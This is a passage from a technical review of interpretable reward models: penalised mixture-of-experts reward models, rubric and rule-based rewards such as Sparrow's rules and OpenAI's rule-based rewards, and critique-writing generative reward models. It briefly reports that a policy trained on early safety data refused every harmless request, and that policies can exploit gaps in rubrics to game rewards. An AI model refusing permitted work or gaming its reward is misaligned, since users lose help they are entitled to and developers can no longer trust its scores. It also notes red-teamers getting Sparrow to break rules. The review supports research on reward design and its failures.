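The same preference pairs may also fit several different sets of components. If labellers split evenly between two answers, they may be two groups with strong opposite views or one group that doesn't care, and the totals for that pair look the same. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, cites a 2019 proof that mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are not identifiable, meaning different mixtures can produce exactly the same choice probabilities. The proof covers the classical model, in which each item has a fixed strength,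 so it suggests that neural reward models may have the same problem but doesn't prove it.

Records of who made each choice supply some of the missing information, but most preference data do not include them. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a part that the whole population shares and a personal part. The method recovered personal directions that had been planted in synthetic data, and the paper also applies it to two real datasets.

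Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, measured how similar the experts become. (This group, based mainly at Saarland University, is not the one behind ArmoRM.) In a mixture trained without further constraints, the router gave every expert nearly the same weight on every prompt. MiCRo's router did the same, partly because its loss penalises unequal weights to stop one expert from dominating.

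*Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, August 2026) reported a more extreme case, in which the 20 experts of a model trained without penalties all learned nearly the same scoring direction. On the pairs where each expert contributed most to the result, that expert and the full model preferred the same answer 99.8% of the time. Removing the expert changed which answer the full model preferred on 0.02% of those pairs.

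### Three penalties

In their June paper, Wang and colleagues kept MiCRo's architecture and added three penalties to the mixture loss:

$$L_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(\pi(x))\big]}{\log K}, \qquad L_{\text{balance}} = -\frac{H(\bar{\pi})}{\log K}, \qquad L_{\text{diverse}} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{corr}(\Delta_i,\Delta_j)^2 .$$

Here $H(\pi) = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$ is the entropy of the routing weights. This entropy divided by $\log K$ is 1 when all experts have equal weight and 0 when one expert has all of it. The sparsity penalty lowers the entropy for each prompt, so the router puts most of the weight on a few experts. The balance penalty raises the entropy of $\bar{\pi}$, the average weights over a batch of prompts, so that different prompts go to different experts. In the diversity penalty, $\Delta_k$ is expert $k$'s score for the chosen answer minus its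 score for the rejected one, and the penalty grows when two experts' differences rise and fall together. The three penalties usually had weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.

To test whether the experts would specialise, the team used Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of Reddit questions and answers in which upvotes indicate which answer people preferred. They grouped its forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) and trained models with five experts on pairs of answers, without category labels. Afterwards they labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which it received the most weight. Purity is the share of an expert's top 50 test prompts that belong to its category. Specialisation is an expert's accuracy on its category minus the average accuracy of all the experts on that category.

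| | Accuracy | Routing entropy | Correlation between experts | Categories found | Purity | Specialisation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 70.7% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mixture without penalties | 72.9% | 0.996 | 0.594 | 67% | 60.8% | −0.4 |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 1.000 | 0.525 | 42% | 50.3% | 0.2 |
| Mixture with three penalties | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.010 | 100% | 84.8% | 5.6 |

Averaged over three runs, only the model with all three penalties found all four categories. The model without penalties reached 60.8% purity, but an expert labeled "academic" would reach about 41% on randomly chosen prompts, because 41% of the test prompts are academic.

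The sparsity, balance and diversity penalties worked only together. With sparsity alone, the router sent every prompt to the same expert. Adding balance spread the prompts out, but the experts barely specialised and still scored answers alike, with a correlation of 0.78, until diversity was added. The penalty weights also matter a good deal. In single runs, raising the balance weight from 0.5 to 1 lowered purity from 86% to 67%, and raising the sparsity weight to 1 as well lowered it to 55%.

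The penalties lowered accuracy by 2.7 points compared with the unconstrained mixture, mostly on academic and professional questions, where the router often gave the most weight to an expert that wasn't the best. In one run, the expert labelled "fiction" was also the most accurate of the five on academic and professional questions. So a label shows where the router uses an expert most, but the expert may also be good at other kinds of questions.

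### Steering and personalisation

If an expert's label describes what the expert does, giving that expert more weight should shift verdicts in a predictable direction. The team tested this on RPR with ten experts. During training, each prompt stated the criterion that mattered, such as clarity or creativity. At test time, they removed the criterion from the prompt, chose the expert whose top prompts most often involved it, and raised that expert's weight by hand.

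The next test used pairs that the model got wrong with this expert removed. At full weight, the expert corrected more than 60% of them. Random guessing would correct half, but it would also reverse half of the correct verdicts, and the paper reports that few correct verdicts changed. Averaged over four weights, the penalised model corrected 4.2 points more than the best alternative. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many verdicts, so part of the effect comes from differences between the experts rather than from the accuracy of their labels. The test covered 17 criteria with ten experts, so some experts had to represent more than one criterion.

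The larger benefit was in personalisation. The team trained 20 experts on a general preference dataset called preference-700K, froze them, and used Hedge to retrain only the router on 50 RPR examples for each of seven attributes. Average accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1% with the penalties, and by 9.6 points to 53.5% without them. The architecture and the adaptation method were the same in both models, so the difference comes from the experts. Retraining the router only shifts weight between experts, which achieves little if they all prefer the same answers.

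The advantage varied with the training data. Training on human votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, gave gains of 21.8 points with penalties and 16.4 without. An ensemble method called HyRe scored slightly higher than either, at 80.0% against 79.2% for the penalised mixture.

A developer can also look at which expert gained the most weight during adaptation. For factual accuracy, it was an expert for summarising a given text, which makes sense. For innovativeness, it was an expert for questions with a false or absurd premise. The paper calls such matches plausible, but it is easy to explain almost any match after seeing it.

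### What an expert does with the answers

All these labels come from the prompts that an expert receives. An expert with the description "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" might reward correct proofs, long proofs or confident ones, and its routing weights would be identical in each case. The router never sees the answers. Wang and colleagues raised this objection to their own earlier method in August and proposed a different measure, the contribution contrast (CoCo):

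$$\Delta c_k = \pi_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_k(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big].$$

An expert's contribution to a comparison is its routing weight times the difference between its scores for the two answers. The sign shows which answer the expert favours, and the size shows how strongly it affects the comparison. The contributions of all experts add up to the total difference in reward between the two answers. A language model describes each expert by identifying what the ten pairs with its largest contributions, regardless of sign, have in common.

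The choice of measure determines which pairs the language model sees. In this made-up example, one expert judges three pairs of answers:

| Pair | Routing weight | Score difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two nearly equal proofs | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.048 |
| A polite and a rude reply | 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.060 |
| A worked solution and a bare answer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 |

The expert's contribution is largest for the worked solution, where its scores differ clearly and its routing weight is high enough for the difference to affect the reward. Ranking by routing weight alone selects the proofs, which the expert scores almost equally, while ranking by score difference alone selects the polite and rude replies, even though the router gives the expert almost no weight on that prompt.

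The resulting descriptions cover the style and content of answers as well as their topics. On Reddit data, one expert rewards "blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies", and another rewards answers to legal questions that cite statutes and give practical steps. On preference-700K, however, three of the 20 experts received the same description, about following output formats exactly.

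The team also changed the training, applying the three penalties to the contributions instead of the routing weights (and, for diversity, instead of the raw score differences). They compared the new model with their June model and with SARM and WIMHF, two methods based on sparse autoencoders. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the measure used to interpret a component and a language model's judgement of whether new examples fit the component's description. The last two columns use each component's top-ranked examples, from the top 1% to the top 10%. They show how often the component agrees with the full model on these examples, and how often removing the component changes the verdict.

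| Data and method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Agreement with full model | Verdict changes on removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **preference-700K** | | | | |
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.06 | 64.4% | 0.7% |
| WIMHF | 60.4% | 0.20 | 59.7% | 7.2% |
| June model, routing weights | 84.4% | 0.26 | 87.9% | 0.6% |
| CoCo | 83.6% | 0.36 | 97.4% | 1.3% |
| **Reddit** | | | | |
| SARM | 62.7% | 0.16 | 68.3% | 1.4% |
| WIMHF | 65.5% | 0.23 | 62.6% | 8.9% |
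| June model, routing weights | 70.4% | 0.34 | 61.6% | 2.2% |
| CoCo | 68.6% | 0.42 | 92.9% | 7.2% |

CoCo has the highest fidelity on both datasets, and five human annotators also rated its groups of examples the most coherent. Still, a correlation of about 0.4 means a description predicts an expert's behaviour only loosely. The high agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a large contribution pulls the total towards the expert's own preference, so pairs with large contributions tend to show agreement. The model with nearly identical experts scored 99.8% on the same measure.

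### When removing an expert changes little

Removing an expert is the more demanding test because it intervenes on the model. In CoCo, even among the pairs where an expert contributes most, removing it reverses 1.3% of verdicts on preference-700K and 7.2% on Reddit.

This may be because most of an expert's top pairs are comparisons that any of the experts would get right. On preference-700K, experts were right on 94.4% of their own top pairs, and the other experts averaged only 1.7 points less on the same pairs. The description of the top expert may be accurate about what it responds to, but "the model preferred this answer because of its step-by-step calculation" would be a poor explanation if 19 other experts preferred it as well.

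Counting changed verdicts is a coarse measure, though, because a policy in training receives the size of the reward, and removing an expert could shrink the gap between two answers without reversing it. The results also vary erratically with the number of experts. On Reddit, removing an expert from CoCo changed 6.6% of verdicts with five experts, 0.1% with ten and 7.9% with 20, while the June method reached 26.7% with five. When the team ranked pairs in the same trained model by routing weight instead of contribution, removal changed slightly more verdicts (8.3% against 7.9%). Contribution contrast selects pairs on which the expert's own judgement is more accurate and closer to the model's, but it does not find the pairs that depend most on the expert.

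This limits what a developer can repair. Two of the 20 preference-700K experts score generic or rambling exposition above direct answers, a flaw that an inspection should find. Shen and colleagues suggest switching off any expert that gives unusually high scores to the rejected answers in safety tests, and a developer could do the same with these two. But if switching off one expert rarely changes a verdict, even where its contribution is largest, it will seldom correct a wrong one. The developer would have to find every expert that shares the flaw, or retrain the model.

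## Rewards built from written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, each with a weight, that someone writes before training. A language model called the verifier then checks every answer against the list. With a mixture of experts, by contrast, a person has to inspect the experts after training to work out what each one rewards.

### From verdicts to a reward

For each criterion $k$ with weight $w_k$, the verifier returns a verdict $g_k$, which is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. Criteria that describe something unwanted have negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

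$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\,g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|} .$$

Suppose the rubric for a medical question has a weight of 5 for naming the right drug, 3 for giving the dose and −2 for recommending a dangerous combination. An answer that names the drug but leaves out the dose earns 5 points for the drug and 2 for not recommending the combination, out of a possible 10, so its reward is 0.7. With the dose, its reward would be 1.0. An empty answer would still get 0.2, because it doesn't recommend the combination either.

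Developers often train on such rewards with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A criterion therefore affects training only when the answers in a group score differently on it. If every answer names the right drug, the criterion for naming it has no effect on training for that prompt, even if it has the largest weight. Developers therefore can't tell from the weights alone what the policy is learning.

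### Sparrow's rules

An early version of this approach came from DeepMind. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes training a chatbot called Sparrow with 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." In one task, human judges chose the best of several replies. In another, each judge received a single rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then reported whether it had.

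The team trained a separate reward model on each kind of judgement. One predicted which reply people would prefer. The other took a conversation and the text of a rule as input and estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken the rule. The final reward added the preference score to the average rule score, along with automatic checks for valid format and brevity.

People who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. Raters agreed more when the team combined their answers about specific rules (0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) than when they judged the same conversations against one general rule about harm (0.37). Specific rules also improved the reward model. A classifier that read the rules detected violations with an AUC of 0.85 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), compared with 0.77 for one trained on the same conversations to detect harm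 in general.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI's version gives the judging to a language model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break a policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no propositions about the answer, for instance that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgemental language. A grader model assesses each proposition, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$. (A few further features combine several propositions, such as those that make up an ideal refusal.) The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness:

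$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i .$$

To set the weights, the team generated answers of known quality for each prompt. For a request that the chatbot should refuse, they generated a good refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the answers correctly. For each pair in which answer $a$ should beat answer $b$, the loss is $\max(0,\,1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a))$, which is zero when $a$ leads by at least 1. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in minutes.

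A weight fitted this way corrects one particular reward model. If that model already gave low scores to judgemental refusals, the weight on judgemental language could be small even if the developers cared a great deal about avoiding it.

Mu and colleagues kept the rules out of the preference data because their first human-labelled safety comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals to harmless requests, and the policy trained on them refused every harmless request in the evaluation. They fixed the data before making the comparison below, in which team members judged answers without knowing which model had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

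| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based version has the best balance, but a developer who could tolerate no unsafe answers would still choose the model trained on human safety data. The rules needed much less human labour. The researchers hand-labelled 518 answers to tune the grader's prompts.

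### A separate rubric for each prompt

Sparrow's rules and OpenAI's propositions apply to broad classes of conversation, whereas *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the training-data company Scale AI (2025), gives every prompt its own rubric. It covers about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics, each from a question and a reference answer. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours, the rubric gives a weight of 5 to recommending about 150 mEq (milliequivalents), 4 to explaining why only a partial correction is safe, and 2 to interpreting one of the patient's blood values.

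The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, using the small model GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and compared two ways of computing the reward. In explicit aggregation, the verifier judges each criterion separately and a formula adds up the weighted verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the verifier reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10.

The implicit version did best overall. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. But implicit aggregation produces no separate verdict on each criterion, so someone inspecting the reward can read the criteria but cannot trace how they led to a given rating.

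A further experiment on 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations shows where the gain came from:

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

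A reference answer and a model-written rubric each added about 8 points alone, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. So the rubric format helps, but much of the benefit depends on having the right answer supplied. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favours policies trained on them, and the main comparison used GPT-4o-mini both to train the policies and to grade them afterwards. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice test, which has neither problem.

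Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% with complete rubrics to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

Removing the "pitfall" criteria, which describe typical mistakes, left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at anticipating such mistakes, but the wording of the criteria may also explain the result. Their explicit formula gives pitfalls a positive weight, on the assumption that each one describes a virtue, such as avoiding misinformation. But the rubric-writing model's instructions require pitfalls to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so a literal verifier would give credit for leaving the risks out. The paper's science example is worded the opposite way. Because the criteria are written out, an outsider can find this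 inconsistency by reading, which would not be possible with an opaque reward model.

### Checklists and generated rubrics

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) extends the idea from expert questions to ordinary requests. The method first samples answers of varying quality from small models. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then lists ways an answer could fail, turns them into yes-or-no requirements, and weights each from 0 to 100. The resulting dataset has 130,000 checklists.

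The same large model scores each answer on each requirement from 0 to 100, and the method averages 25 such scores. When code can check a requirement exactly, such as whether a text contains three commas, a program checks it as well and the method averages the two results. An answer that fails the program's check can therefore still get up to half the credit for that requirement. The method uses the weighted totals only to pick the better of two answers, and the policy trains on those pairs.

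Training with checklists was the only method tested that improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks. It raised the model's scores on two measures of instruction following, from 78.1 to 84.1 on InFoBench and from 77.3 to 78.6 on IFEval. Training with ArmoRM's scores raised InFoBench to 83.5 but lowered IFEval to 76.0. Training with the same judge but no checklist gave 76.1 and 75.2, so the improvement came from the checklists and not just from a capable judge. The paper's title is still an overstatement, since a conventional reward model did considerably better on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

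Much of the work since then has tried to improve generated rubrics. The prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) requires criteria with clear pass-or-fail boundaries and forbids vague words such as "good". The authoring guide for *GIM* (2026), a benchmark, tells contributors to test one fact at a time. For example, "identifies the god of war as Ares, the son of Zeus and Hera" would become two criteria, so that a verifier never has to decide how to score a half-correct answer.

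*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of generating rubrics by how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score. Rubrics from a single prompt to a language model did this 70.1% of the time, and existing methods that refine a first draft reached up to 74.0%. Three small models trained to write rubrics did worse, at 63.9% to 68.5%, though their size may explain this. The paper's own method, which looks for bad answers that satisfy a rubric and then repairs the rubric, reached 77.1%.

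Better rubrics can also produce better policies. *Rubricon* (2026) trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on rubrics from two generators and tested it on HealthBench, which uses expert-written rubrics. Training on the rubrics that had gone through two rounds of refinement gave higher scores at every checkpoint. The same verifier model scored both the training and test answers, so some of the gain could reflect the verifier's biases.

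### Use by developers

Several large developers have published research on written criteria. Mu and colleagues based their experiments on the kind of pipeline OpenAI would use for a chatbot, with models up to about the size of GPT-4, but they wrote a simplified policy for the paper. Apple helped develop the checklist method, which was tested on another company's models. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model that generates its own criteria and weights for each query before scoring the answers.

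*DR Tulu* (2025) presents a research assistant trained on rubrics that change during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls rubric-based training a standard method for tasks without checkable answers. That paper also comes from Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the method. These papers show that developers have built and tested rubric rewards, but they are weak evidence about the criteria used to train any particular commercial chatbot.

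### What a person can inspect

If a written criterion rewards the wrong thing, a developer can rewrite it and get different verdicts without collecting new ratings, because the text is part of the verifier's input. This is an advantage over ArmoRM's named heads, whose names are only for human readers. Renaming a head would leave every score the same.

With explicit aggregation, a developer can also see which verdicts produced the score. In the example with a reward of 0.7, 0.5 came from the drug and 0.2 from the absence of the dangerous combination. This breakdown is complete only if the rubric is the whole reward. OpenAI's version adds the score of an opaque reward model. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the rubric counts for half the reward, and separate scores for format, citations and searching make up the rest.

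How the verifier reaches a verdict remains hidden. It might return 1 because the answer meets the criterion, or because the answer is long and sounds confident. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several verifiers with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the vote on about 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier in *Rubrics as Rewards*, agreed on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, and most of its errors gave credit where the stronger models did not. If errors were independent, GPT-OSS-120B would match the vote on every criterion of an eight-item rubric about half the time, and GPT-4o-mini would do so on 11% of science rubrics of that length.

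Training can make a verifier more accurate without making it easier to understand. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains a verifier to match the median verdict of several frontier models. The training rewards only the output fields a program can check, such as the verdict, and leaves the verifier's written reasoning unsupervised.

A rubric also doesn't score qualities it omits. Yang, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the capital gives this answer full marks, and a policy in training can learn to exploit such gaps. Glaese and colleagues found the same limit in Sparrow's rules. When people probed for harm in general, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered.

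Some harms show up only across many answers, so judging each answer separately cannot detect them. For example, Sparrow could obey its rule against stereotypes in every reply and still rarely mention women when people asked about notable scientists. Reinforcement learning raised its score on one test of gender stereotypes from 0.06 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means the model always favours the stereotype.

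### Who reads the rubrics

A person could read Sparrow's 23 rules in fifteen minutes. Gunjal and colleagues compared prompt-specific rubrics with four fixed criteria (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness). They found that the fixed criteria trained worse policies and concluded that generic criteria miss what particular prompts require.

That comparison favours the prompt-specific rubrics, because a model wrote them from reference answers. If a criterion specifies about 150 mEq, the verifier doesn't need to know the right dose, as it would if the criterion only required correct information. Pairing the fixed list with a reference answer would have made the test fairer. The checklist method combines prompt-specific criteria with one universal requirement, to answer the request directly and in a suitable tone. Its developers added this requirement after early models produced overviews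 of an answer instead of the answer itself.

The disadvantage of prompt-specific rubrics is that there are so many to check. The medical dataset from *Rubrics as Rewards* contains 154,808 criteria. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take about 1,290 hours, or 32 working weeks, and the reader would need medical training to notice a wrong dose. Errors do get through. The paper's science example asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", and the rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining what they do.

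Reading a sample is more realistic. For *C2* (2026), the researchers read 80 rubrics from each of two generators without knowing which had written them, and sorted the errors by type. They found that training made the rubrics clearer overall but raised the share with too many constraints from 12.5% to 18.8%. A sample of this size reveals common faults but can easily miss rare ones. A fault that appears in none of 80 sampled rubrics could still affect up to 3.7% of the total (at 95% confidence), or about 740 rubrics in the medical dataset.

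Developers can also reduce how much reviewers have to read. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) condenses rubrics of 20 to 30 items into two to five broader dimensions. For 20,000 prompts, that still leaves at least 40,000 dimensions, and broader wording gives the verifier more discretion. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that many criteria are near-copies of generic templates such as "well-organized". A reviewer could group these and read each template once, but would still need to check prompt-specific facts individually.

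People cannot review rubrics before training if the rubrics do not exist yet. DR Tulu's criteria change during training, and in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the policy being trained also writes rubrics for its own later training. A person could approve the procedure in advance but would have to check the criteria during training.

As a compromise, people can write a short list of principles and let a model derive the criteria for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats such principles as a starting point that a generator adapts to the prompt. People can read and debate the principles, but turning them into criteria then depends on a model's judgement. DeepSeek-GRM derives its criteria while it scores the answers, so they are part of the text it generates before the score.

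## Reward models that write out their reasons

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of the answers, usually called a critique, before it gives a verdict or a score. DeepSeek-GRM, which derives its own criteria for each query, is one example. Developers hope to learn from the critique why an answer scored well, and to get a more accurate score. An ordinary reward model has to reach its score in a single pass through the network, whereas a model that writes can first redo a calculation or check a claim.

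### From a critique to a score

The model receives the prompt, one or more answers and an instruction to assess them. It then writes a critique one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Training a policy requires a numerical score, which developers get in three main ways.

The simplest of these models write a critique that ends with a rating, which a program then extracts. *Sailing by the Stars*, a 2025 survey of reward models, gives the example of a critique rating a response 3 out of 5. Pairwise versions instead name the better of two responses.

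Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, use the probability of a verdict token. (This group, mostly at Google DeepMind, is not the one that combined attribute heads with a Bradley–Terry head.) After the critique $c$, the text continues with the question $I$, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability that the next token is "Yes":

$$r(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x,\, y,\, c,\, I), \qquad c \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y).$$

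The third way keeps the scalar head of an ordinary reward model but gives it the critique as input, along with the prompt and the answer. *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design, called CLoud.

Suppose a user asks how many minutes are in two and a half hours, and a model answers 130. A critique might read, "The answer converts two hours to 120 minutes correctly but counts the half hour as 10 minutes instead of 30. The total should be 150." A reward model that states its rating might then write "2 out of 10". A verdict-token model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.04, and a scalar head might return −1.7, which is meaningful only when compared with another answer's score.

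Because the model samples its critiques, a second critique of the same answer can differ from the first. If two more critiques give probabilities of 0.10 and 0.91, the latter because the critique overlooked the mistake, the average score across all three is 0.35. Zhang and colleagues average over 32 critiques by default.

In all three designs, the network computes the score from the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ as well as the critique $c$, so the score can depend on features of the answer that the critique doesn't mention. In a rubric with explicit aggregation, by contrast, the reward is only a sum of the verdicts.

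### How the models learn to write critiques

The methods of 2024 taught critique-writing by imitation. Ankner and colleagues started from pairs of answers and had a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, choose the better answer and write a critique of each. They trained a smaller Llama model to imitate these critiques, then had it write critiques of its own for the same answers. Finally they added the scalar head and trained on the self-written critiques with a combined loss:

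$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}},c_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}},c_{\text{rejected}})\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{critique}} .$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with critiques as extra input. The second keeps the model able to write them.

Zhang and colleagues worked on mathematics, where each solution is either right or wrong. For grade-school problems, they had Gemini 1.0 Pro write the training critiques and kept only those with the correct verdict. That filter is weak, since a random guess is right half the time, so they also showed Gemini a reference solution. This made errors easier to locate and clearly improved the resulting verifier. They never gave the verifier itself reference solutions, in training or in use. They also trained it to write correct solutions alongside critiques, which made it better at checking them, although too much solution data made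 it worse.

DeepSeek-GRM relies more on reinforcement learning. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* describes how the model writes its own criteria, which the developers call principles, assesses every answer against them, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. In the first training stage, the developers fine-tuned the model on its own outputs. They discarded outputs whose scores disagreed with the labels, and they also dropped queries that the model always got right. For queries the model rarely got right, they told it which answer was best and asked it to assess the answers again. Some of the critiques written with this hint took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

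In the second stage, DeepSeek-GRM itself becomes a policy and trains with GRPO. An output earns +1 if the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise. (For a single answer, the score has to match the label.)

*RM-R1* (2025) trains reward models the way reasoning models are trained, to write out long chains of thought before they answer. It first trains an instruction-following model on high-quality synthetic reasoning about which answer is better, then applies reinforcement learning on preference data. The same year, researchers at Meta published J1, a family of judge models also trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning before they give a verdict.

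### What a single critique adds

The accuracy gains look large in the original papers. Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud with ordinary reward models built on the same Llama base models. With one critique per answer, CLoud was more accurate on RewardBench by 4.65 percentage points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. They also used each reward model to choose the best of 16 answers to each of the 500 difficult requests in ArenaHard. CLoud's choices beat a fixed opponent more often than the ordinary models' choices did, by 1.84 percentage points at the smaller size and 0.89 at the larger.

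The ordinary models learned only from the 405-billion-parameter model's choices, however, not from its critiques, so some of the gain may come from training on those critiques rather than from writing a critique before scoring. The result also depends on training the head on self-written critiques. When the head learned from the large model's critiques instead, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points at the smaller size, which is more than the advantage over the ordinary model.

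The DeepSeek team rebuilt several reward model designs on one base model, Gemma-2-27B, with as much of the same training data as each design could use. PPE is the test suite from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Its "correctness" part has checkable answers, and its "preference" part uses human choices. RMB is another reward model benchmark.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Overall |
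|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no critique | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 critiques and a filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

CLoud's advantage over the Bradley–Terry model almost disappears here. The base model and data differ from those of Ankner and colleagues, and a competing group's reimplementation may not be the best version of the method, but the gain clearly doesn't carry over automatically. DeepSeek-GRM with one critique is 1.3 points ahead of the Bradley–Terry model overall. It leads by 11 points on RMB but trails by 7 on the tasks with checkable answers, where one might have expected written reasoning to help most.

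Without the principles, DeepSeek-GRM loses that lead, scoring 67.5 with one critique, slightly below the model that writes nothing. A preliminary experiment suggests that the quality of the principles matters too. On the harder chat questions of RewardBench, the untrained Gemma model improved from 59.1 to 64.0 with its own principles and to 68.0 with a selected set from GPT-4o. On a test of instruction following, its own principles made almost no difference. The selected set has an unfair advantage, since the team kept only principles that had led GPT-4o to rank those same answers correctly. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can change the scores by editing the principles.

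The evidence for critiques is better in mathematics, because Zhang and colleagues also trained a verifier that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately. It differs from the full version mainly in writing no critique, and it performed about as well as an ordinary scalar verifier or slightly better. Adding critiques improved performance substantially. In one case, the scalar verifier scored a solution 0.999 even though it overlooked the word "each" in a problem about streaming subscriptions. The critique-writing verifier located the faulty step and scored the solution 0.0015.

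The paper's headline figures overstate how much critiques help. On abstract algebra questions, for example, accuracy rose from 37.9% for one solution with no verifier to 53.5% when the generative verifier chose among 32 solutions. A scalar verifier choosing from the same solutions reached 50%, so the generative verifier added 3.5 points, using 32 critiques per solution. On college mathematics, the scalar verifier reached 53.0%. The generative verifier did better with even one critique per solution and reached 56.1% with 32.

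*RM-R1* reports that its models outperform larger ones by up to 4.9% on average. This comparison is harder to interpret because the models differ in base model and training data as well as in whether they reason.

### What repeated sampling adds

An ordinary reward model returns the same score every time for the same response, so running it again is useless. A generative reward model can write a different critique each time, so developers can sample several and average their scores to reduce some of the error. The benefit varies a lot between designs.

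Sampling several critiques per answer helped CLoud very little. With up to 16 critiques, accuracy on the reasoning questions of RewardBench rose by at most 0.70 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and other categories did not improve. Only reasoning problems with one or two steps benefited consistently. On longer ones, accuracy declined after eight critiques. The DeepSeek team's version of CLoud gained 0.3 points from eight samples. The team observed that its critiques varied widely between samples while its scores hardly changed, which is a reason to suspect that the scalar head makes limited use of the critique.

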